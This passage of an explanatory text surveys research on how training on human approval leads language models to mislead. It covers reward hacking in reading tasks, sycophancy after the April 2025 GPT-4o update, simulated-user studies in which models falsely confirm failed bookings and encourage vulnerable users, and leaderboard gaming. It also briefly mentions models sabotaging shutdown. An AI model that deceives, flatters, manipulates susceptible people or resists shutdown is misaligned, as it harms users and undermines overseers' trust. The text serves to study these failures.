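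The original experiment belongs in the top left. Chandna and colleagues moved it to the bottom right by giving both models the whole story. Accuracy had fallen from roughly 52% to 50% in the original experiment, but in their version it rose from 49% to 72%, and the learned reward rose too. They used the general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, so ordinary preference data was enough to teach the model to answer more accurately once both models had the full story.

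However, the repair changed several things at once. The old base policy, Llama 2, couldn't take in stories of this length, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, whereas in the original it chose first and justified the choice afterwards. And they warned it in the new instructions that a checker would mark any quotation that didn't match the story.

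To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to explain why the model hadn't become more accurate. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, didn't come back. Something about the new model or the new instructions must have removed it, but they didn't test these separately. This result contradicts their claim at one point in the critique that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information.

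The definition also doesn't count flat accuracy as reward hacking. It therefore leaves out the result that matters most here, in which Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers while accuracy stayed roughly flat. Chandna and colleagues didn't run a human study, which would be needed to see whether the repaired model still misled people.

A model can become more accurate and more misleading at the same time. The repaired model's wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 in every 100. If the false positive rate had risen from 40% to 65%, as in the invented example, raters would have approved about 20 wrong answers in every 100 before training (40% of 51) and about 18 afterwards (65% of 28). Users would be slightly less likely to believe a wrong answer, but any wrong answer they did get would be much harder to catch. Whether this happened in the repaired experiment is unknown.

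Chandna and colleagues found milder problems in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could encourage dense code with fewer helper functions, which might explain the puzzling loss of readability. They didn't rerun this experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. They also didn't test the task-specific reward model, although it had the same blind spot.

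### Was the flaw a bug or the point?

The original researchers stood by their claim. They told Chandna and colleagues that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information. Nobody can check a long article against every argument in a few minutes, so a reward model without the article represents a rater who doesn't have time to read it. They had not prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception directly. As for the shortened stories, they said that popular training software often cuts text off and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. They accepted that what counts as "unintended" is debatable.

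The defence works better for the reward model than for the policy. Hurried raters do reward arguments they can't check, and withholding the story from the reward model is an extreme way to imitate that. Judges in the earlier debate studies that the researchers cite as precedent didn't see the full text either, but unlike the reward model, they had help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer.

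Hiding most of the story from the policy prevents it from answering accurately, and doesn't imitate any weakness in raters. A developer can test whether training favours persuasion over accuracy only if the policy is able to answer accurately. Companies may well cut off long documents by accident, but the lesson there is to check what the model can see, which is a much narrower warning than the one in the original paper's title.

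A better argument for taking the experiment seriously is that some tasks put a model in this position without any bug. A model working at the limit of its ability often can't find the right answer, and raters often can't check its answers. If training includes many such tasks, convincing arguments for wrong answers may be the main thing it can reward. Developers have a reason to leave out tasks that a model almost never gets right, since the model learns little of use from them, but they can identify these tasks only if they know the right answers.

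Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims about a model's behaviour need different evidence from claims about what caused it. In one study they cite, models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. A follow-up found that much of this came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task, so the behaviour was real but didn't show a drive for self-preservation.

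The behavioural result is fairly strong. Raters with the story in front of them, and money at stake, approved many more of the wrong answers after the model was trained, and the critique doesn't dispute this. The model's arguments worked on these raters even though they were selected using a reward model that had no access to the story. The evidence that standard RLHF causes this by default is much weaker. For the reading task, the only attempt to give both the policy and the reward model the necessary information made the policy more accurate. The programming result has held up better, but it came from a handwritten reward rule that left out most of the official tests.

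Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems that optimised for users' own feedback. Their doubts are about training on paid annotators' ratings, and about how large the effect is when the training works as intended.

### Indifference to truth

A policy that answers "B" to almost every question and then writes an argument for B is producing what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called *bullshit*, meaning statements made without regard to whether they are true. It isn't lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, and the policy has no estimate of which answer is right.

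*Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It introduces a "Bullshit Index" that measures how indifferent a model's statements are to the truth, and distinguishes four forms. A model selling a heater might produce any of these:

- *Empty rhetoric* sounds good and contains almost no information, such as "This heater redefines what comfort can be."
- *Paltering* misleads with true statements. "No customer has ever reported a fault" is true of a heater that went on sale this morning.
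- *Weasel words* avoid commitment, as in "Many experts suggest it may lower your bills."
- *Unverified claims* are specific but have no support, such as "It cuts heating costs by 30%."

The researchers tested models on three sets of prompts, including a new one with 2,400 scenarios for 100 different AI assistants. They report that fine-tuning with RLHF made bullshit significantly worse. In political contexts, weasel words were the most common form. This supports the idea that training on approval can weaken the link between what a model says and what is true, even in tasks without cut-off stories. But the researchers designed the new scenarios to test for bullshit, so the results don't show how common it is in everyday use. The index measures the model's statements and doesn't show whether anybody believes them.

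Asking models to reason step by step before answering made empty rhetoric and paltering worse. This is a reason to be cautious about the repaired reading experiment, where reasoning first was one of several changes. Reasoning can help a model find the right answer in a story, but when the model is trying to sell something, the extra steps may only make it more persuasive.

Paltering is also hard to measure with the methods used for QuALITY and APPS, which count each output as right or wrong. Every sentence about the heater's fault record is true, so a fact-checker would pass the output, and these methods would not count a rater who approved it as mistaken.

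## What happens when users' own thumbs-up becomes the reward?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The changes included a new reward signal made from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see there was a problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

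Users rate answers about their own marriages, health and plans, so a model trained on their ratings can earn high ratings by telling them what they hope to hear.

### The GPT-4o update

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier of its two accounts, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and overlooking how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer account, published on 2 May, explains how the update passed OpenAI's checks. The company often tests small training changes separately and then combines them. This update combined better use of user feedback, changes involving the chatbot's memory, and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

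The combined model also generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough to hold back a model with good test results. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

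The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a company trains a model to earn more thumbs-ups, finding that users like the model shows that the training worked, but not that the answers are better. The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's written specification of how it should behave, so they could notice a problem that users' ratings would not reveal.

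OpenAI is less certain about what caused the sycophancy than about these events. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed once they were combined. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither account reports an experiment that could separate these causes, such as retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so the episode doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

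It is easy to see how a new signal could have this effect, even if most of the reward still comes from the old one. Suppose the primary reward scores correcting replies 0.5 above agreeing ones, while the thumbs signal scores agreeing replies 1.0 above correcting ones. The base policy agrees with the user's mistake 40% of the time, and β is 4, as in one row of the earlier table on optimisation pressure. Training on a weighted average of the two signals gives these results:

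| Weight on thumbs | Difference in combined reward | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 in favour of correcting | 8% |
| 20% | 0.2 in favour of correcting | 23% |
| 33% | None | 40% |
| 50% | 0.25 in favour of agreeing | 64% |

With a 20% weight on thumbs, the combined reward still favours corrections, but the model agrees with mistakes almost three times as often as before. A developer who checked only which kind of reply scored higher would miss this increase. OpenAI hasn't said in either account how much weight the thumbs signal had.

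After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let volunteers try models earlier. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings, and said they were often useful.

### Training on nothing but thumbs

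Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tried a simpler experiment, in which a model's main reward was approval from simulated users.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chat model on these ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model. The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, whereas standard RLHF uses pairs of answers.

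The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

- *Therapy.* Users say they badly want to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and upvote replies that support them. The model learned to encourage them, and even gave advice on how to go about it.
- *Bookings.* The user wants a ticket, but the booking software returns an error that only the model can see. Users tend to downvote replies that mention the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to ask for more details as if nothing had happened.
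- *Advice.* Users wonder whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who try it have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- *Politics.* The model can infer the user's views from a question about a political issue. It learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme they were.

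The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because the original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations and the algorithm could discover new behaviour only by random sampling. Slight differences between acceptable replies may have been enough to steer training in the direction that earned more reward. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

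### When only a few users are susceptible

Realistically, not everyone in a therapy conversation would upvote encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The background information made susceptible users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others seem independent. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the background information didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

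The other 98% of users can't prevent this if the model is able to tell the groups apart. Suppose susceptible users upvote encouragement 90% of the time and sensible advice 10% of the time, and everyone else does the opposite. A model that gives everyone sensible advice earns upvotes in 88.4% of conversations. If it encourages the susceptible users and still gives everyone else sensible advice, the figure rises to 90%. The developer sees a small improvement, and someone who reads 20 random conversations has about a two-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong.

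Annotators are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations has even more information about them. Williams and colleagues point out that the same ability to adapt to individual users makes useful personalisation possible.

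Standard tests often missed the problem. The researchers ran their trained models on a toxicity benchmark and on the sycophancy tests that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had published in 2023. Scores often stayed the same even when every simulated user in training had been susceptible, and the model trained with only 2% susceptible users scored no worse than before training. General test questions don't contain the hints about the user that set off the harmful replies.

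### Fixes that made the problem harder to see

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up to 75% of the training data. The models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests did improve, so a developer could have concluded that the fix worked while the model was still encouraging vulnerable users in therapy conversations.

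Filtering the rated conversations worked somewhat better. Another language model removed those it classified as harmful, so that an upvote could no longer reward them. The researchers tried general instructions, a written list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and training against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. These methods often reduced harm, but none was clearly best.

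In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had trouble detecting this as harmful because a warning about the weather is often good advice. Users would also find it harder to notice than a fake booking, which they eventually discover when there's no ticket, because they may never learn that the software failed if they decide to stay at home.

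In the therapy and political settings, the filter was good at removing overtly harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them. It trained only on borderline replies that the filter had classified as harmless, and its own replies became more harmful than those.

Asking a model trained in the therapy setting to reason before replying almost never stopped the harmful behaviour. Its reasoning usually justified the reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but caution that written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

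### How realistic are the simulated users?

Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting. They describe the advice setting, where people who try something harmful have a good experience, as unrealistic. They argue that some real users do give ratings like these, and that the 2% result shows that a small minority can be enough.

The booking setting needs the fewest assumptions about people. Nobody can see the error, so even a sensible user may upvote a false confirmation. The timing is realistic too, since the user rates the conversation before arriving at the airport without a ticket.

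The 2% result depends more on how the simulation was set up. The researchers gave the model background information that reliably distinguished susceptible users from the rest. Real people are harder to sort, and someone may be easily swayed about their health but not about their money. If few susceptible people rate responses, the signal will be weaker than it was in the simulation. A model could still find it with enough users and training, but nobody knows how much of either it would need.

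Companies also combine ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI did. In the simulations, little else in the reward counteracted the thumbs-up ratings, so the results probably overstate what happens when there is also a strong signal for accuracy or safety. They may also understate the harm, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and a real chatbot has much longer to influence somebody. When the researchers extended the conversations to as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much, which they attribute to their training method.

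The researchers didn't train on real people's ratings because it would have been expensive and, in settings like drug use, possibly unethical. They cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from human raters, but that experiment's reading task had missing text, which weakens the support in a way the researchers could not have known in 2024.

### What Claude's users upvoted

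Ratings from real users are available for Claude. In their 2026 study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to grade 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their risk of distorting a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The risk levels were none, mild, moderate and severe. When the researchers compared the models' grades with human ones, more than 95% were within one level.

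A conversation carried a severe risk to a user's beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. The risk was severe for value judgements if the user systematically relied on Claude to decide what was right, and for actions if the user handed Claude decisions in many parts of life. Severe risks were rare, but mild ones were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each category. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

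The researchers then applied the same classification to 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users had given a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The table combines the results with the rates of severe risk that Anthropic published in its summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe risk, December sample | Thumbs-up rate when risk was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate when distortion seemed to have happened |
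|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Users rated risky conversations more favourably than others in all three categories. In the much smaller set of conversations where the harm appeared to have happened, people who had sent a message drafted by Claude and regretted it tended to give a thumbs-down, but people who had adopted false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them, still gave higher ratings than average. So user feedback can reward mistakes that people don't notice, even if it may discourage some of those they discover.

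The drop in ratings is less informative than it appears, because some of the difference must come from how the researchers selected cases. They often identified a distorted action by the user's regret, and someone who regrets sending a drafted message is likely to be unhappy with the conversation. Someone who is pleased with the result may not count as a case at all. Similarly, the researchers recognised false beliefs partly from enthusiastic remarks such as "you've opened my eyes".

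Timing could explain part of the higher ratings for risky conversations. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. The researchers compared risky conversations with the average for the whole period. Because more of the risky conversations came from months with higher ratings, they would score above that average even if users in each month liked risky and ordinary conversations equally. This could account for a gap of up to about four points.

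Sharma and colleagues also compared each subject's popularity with its riskiness across months and found a correlation of 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. The correlations were positive for the highest-risk subjects, which would fit a preference for risky conversations, but they acknowledge that changes in who used or rated Claude could produce the same pattern.

The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them, and who may have had unusually good or bad experiences. Each rating applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a reply that challenged them, so the data can't show whether the risky part of a conversation or the useful part earned the thumbs-up.

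### Does the reward model share this preference?

A developer can avoid some of these problems by collecting thumbs ratings but training on a more careful reward model. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply. For each conversation, they used best-of-N sampling, generating up to 32 replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selecting the one the reward model scored highest.

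When the reward model chose from more replies, the share of disempowering ones changed little. A perfect judge of disempowerment could have reduced it, because better replies were often available. The reward model therefore did little to prevent the problem, but it didn't clearly favor risky replies either, as the thumbs data might suggest it would. The comparison is loose, because real users rated real conversations, while the reward model scored artificial ones designed to cause trouble.

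In one of the paper's examples, the problem is less obvious. A tired user with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". In one reply, the chatbot orders the user to stop working and eat something immediately. In the other, it gives much the same advice, then asks what sounds doable. The reward model scores the first reply at 0.84 and the second at −0.14, although the researchers classify the first as disempowering.

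Telling a hungry person to have a banana probably does little harm. The user asked for a decision, got a sensible one, and would probably still be happy with it the next day. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was noisy and sometimes treated identical advice differently depending on whether the reply added something like "you know best". They also say the higher ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to someone else. A high thumbs-up rate for decisive advice is worrying only if the advice is bad or the person would rather have made the decision themselves.

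### Flattering advice and the other person in the argument

Random assignment can help settle questions that the thumbs data leaves open, because similar people receive different kinds of advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study disputes between people.

The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models still endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time.

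Next, they ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and others to a less agreeable one. The table shows how people who received the sycophantic advice differed from the others:

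| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People rated the sycophantic advice higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. If a developer had used their ratings as the reward, training would have favoured the advice that left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour.

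Making the advice sound less warm and human didn't change its effect on people's judgement, and neither did telling them an AI had written it. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. This suggests that removing compliments and exclamation marks from a chatbot's replies won't fix the problem if the chatbot keeps taking the user's side. A neutral tone might even make a biased answer seem fair.

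The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* includes an exploratory analysis in which sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This omission may explain how the advice affected people, since it is easier to feel wronged when nobody brings up the other side. The experiments didn't test this by adding or removing passages about the other person.

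These results expose a problem that better-informed users wouldn't solve, because even a perfect measure of what users want would leave out other people affected by the advice. A person might learn all the facts, still enjoy having been told they were right, and feel no regret about losing touch with a sibling. On reflection, they could still value the advice highly, but it also harms the sibling, who never gets to rate the conversation.

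Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do, but didn't check whether they later apologised. They compared two kinds of advice, so part of the difference may be because the candid advice made people more willing to repair a relationship. The real disputes had no community verdict, and some participants may have been right not to back down. The smaller effects in that experiment are probably a better guide to ordinary use than those for imagined disputes, but a single conversation can't show what happens to somebody who asks for such advice every week.

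### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI eventually replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, the new model is significantly less sycophantic, and OpenAI made the change despite complaints from users. Those users weren't complaining about the loss of the April update, which lasted only a few days.

The same article relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had optimised GPT-4o specifically for engagement, a stronger claim than anything in the company's two accounts. The newspaper also documented about 50 mental health crises allegedly linked to ChatGPT, three of which ended in death. These reports don't show what training on users' thumbs ratings contributed, but they are a reason to treat sycophancy as more than an annoyance.

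A complaint about losing a model can be better informed than a thumbs-up, because the person may have used the model for months and seen how its advice turned out. But the complaint may also come from attachment. Anthropic found signs of severe attachment to Claude in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, and Sharma and colleagues describe users who were distressed by message limits or the prospect of losing the connection. Some said the chatbot was the only one who understood them. A developer who counted every such complaint in a model's favor would have a reason to keep the model that people found hardest to give up, whether or not it was helping them.

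Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. Yet among conversations that users rated, the share with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Both can be true if the mix of rated conversations changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people have less reason to send a thumbs-down about broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. Either change would alter which responses get rewarded when a developer trains on thumbs ratings, even if the training method stayed the same.

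## What does competition for votes and attention reward?

Developers have a reason to win public votes even if they never train on them, because anyone can see the results, unlike a chatbot's thumbs-ups, which only the company running it sees. A developer can also select for popularity by building several versions of a model and releasing the one people like best. This works like best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of single responses.

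### How votes become a ranking

The best-known public vote takes place on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models chosen by the site. They can continue the conversation, then vote for one model, a tie or "both are bad". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model can't win on its maker's reputation. The votes can also become training data, as they did in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) announced the release of 100,000 votes.

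A simple win rate would be unfair to a model that faced strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as reward models do, but gives a score to each model instead of each response. A regression finds the scores that best predict all the votes. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

### Taking style out of the score

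In 2024 the small, cheap model GPT-4o-mini did surprisingly well on the site. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared its answers with those of the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much of a model's score came from style. They added style to the regression as if it were another competitor. For length, the predicted chance that A beats B becomes

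$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)}} \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

where s is a model's strength and γ is how strongly voters respond to length. Dividing by the total length means that 20 extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (z = 0.33) but very little between answers of 520 and 500 (z = 0.02). The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

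A model's answer is longer than its opponent's in some contests and shorter in others. If the model tends to win more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes those extra wins to length. Suppose model A always writes twice as much as model B and wins 60% of the time, a 70-point lead. If votes across the site put γ at 0.9, length accounts for 52 of those points. With equally long answers, A would be expected to win only about 53% of the time.

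When Li and colleagues applied this correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate length from quality. The correction doesn't help with false answers that look true, so an answer with an invented statistic can still beat one of the same length and formatting. It changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains on the original votes will still reward length.

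The operators have since extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. The site now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick. A different version of the model had reached second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators described that version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta's launch post, also quoted by Willison, attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version".

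The operators published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the public version lacked this expressive style. It later placed below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The rules didn't specifically forbid customised models at the time, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. The votes also reflected real preferences, but anyone who chose Maverick because of its score got a different model from the one people had voted for. The difference between the two scores shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for votes, but not whether the tuned model's answers were less accurate or useful.

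### Choosing the best of many private versions

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models on the site and could choose which one to make public. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

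Choosing the highest score among several versions of a model exaggerates the model's popularity, even if all the versions are equally popular. With 1,000 votes per version against evenly matched opponents, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest of 27 scores will be about 22 points too high on average.

Arena replied that this effect is small and temporary. It criticised a simulation in the study, which suggested gains of 100 points or more, for using an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The rough calculation above gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure seems reasonable. The gain shrinks because new voters don't know which version was lucky, so their votes gradually correct its score.

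But new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from real differences in popularity. If the true scores of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the most popular one will be about 60 points above average, and new votes will confirm its lead. The operators consider it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences. That's a fair answer if voters prefer the winning version for its accuracy or clarity, but if they prefer it for its emojis, the leaderboard will measure their preference correctly and still lead developers to release a model that is no more useful.

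Testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result can't show how much a model would gain in the public vote.

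The operators have adopted some of the study's recommendations. The table compares them with the current rules, published in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested versions | Arena shares results privately, and developers may withdraw a version during testing |
| Limit private versions, for instance to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
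| Give under-tested models more contests | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No quota |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before releasing the model must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules make another Maverick episode less likely, but a company can still test many versions privately and release the one that voters like best.

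### Competing for customers, voters and followers

Companies also use language models to write advertisements, campaign messages and social media posts, which compete directly for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied this competition by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences.

Each task began with a real Amazon product description, political candidate's biography or news article. The model wrote two messages based on it. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, who commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained the model to imitate the message that most of them preferred and, in a second method, also to predict their comments. They told the models to stay truthful throughout.

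The researchers measured falsehood by having GPT-4o compare each message with its source text and flag misleading or invented claims. For example, after training, a model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another message said a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand, across all five kinds of harm in the study, and usually agreed.

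The table shows the results of the second method. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of choices, so the gain is the model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in audience choices | Messages flagged for deception or disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
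| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The share of flagged messages rose in five of the six cases. El and Zou highlight the largest increase, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, in their abstract, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. The abstract also combines some results from different models or training methods, so the matched figures in the table are a better guide to the trade-off.

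Some of the increases are fragile. GPT-4o checked Llama's sales pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged the same share of pitches before and after training, so the whole increase came from the remaining round. The researchers repeated the study with audiences described by age, income and other demographic details instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but disinformation in the election task didn't change on average, and on social media it rose in only one of four cases.

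False claims can't account for most of the gains. Even if every flagged post by the trained Qwen model had won every contest, those posts would explain at most 2.4 points of its 7.5-point gain. For Llama's sales pitches, the limit is 1.3 of 5.9 points. The models probably learned a more appealing way of writing that sometimes led them to invent details, similar to what happened in the political persuasion experiments.

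In El and Zou's test, real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56%). They couldn't inspect the products, though, and the researchers acknowledge that real audiences may know enough to punish some made-up claims.

The gains in the table come from competing with an untrained model, so they may disappear once every competitor trains its own. In the sales task, the two trained versions of each model split the simulated customers almost evenly. A seller might therefore have to train its model just to avoid losing customers to a rival with a trained one. Neither seller would end up with an advantage, and shoppers would see more false claims from both.

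### Rewarding longer conversations

Some chatbot companies compete mainly for people's time. In an early example, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) used engagement as the reward on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters.

They didn't need anyone to rate the replies. They trained one reward model to predict whether the user would keep talking and another to predict whether the user would accept a reply instead of asking for a new one. A third predicted whether both would happen. For each message, a chatbot with 6 billion parameters wrote four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The researchers compared the results over 30 days with those of the same chatbot without a reward model:

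| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued conversation produced the longest chats but brought back fewer people than rewarding accepted replies, possibly because a question or a misunderstanding can keep someone typing without giving them much reason to return. Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to quality. For example, delaying replies by one second made conversations 3% shorter.

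Explicit ratings were of little use on this app. Users gave the top rating of four stars 84% of the time, and a reward model trained to predict that rating had no clear effect on conversation length.

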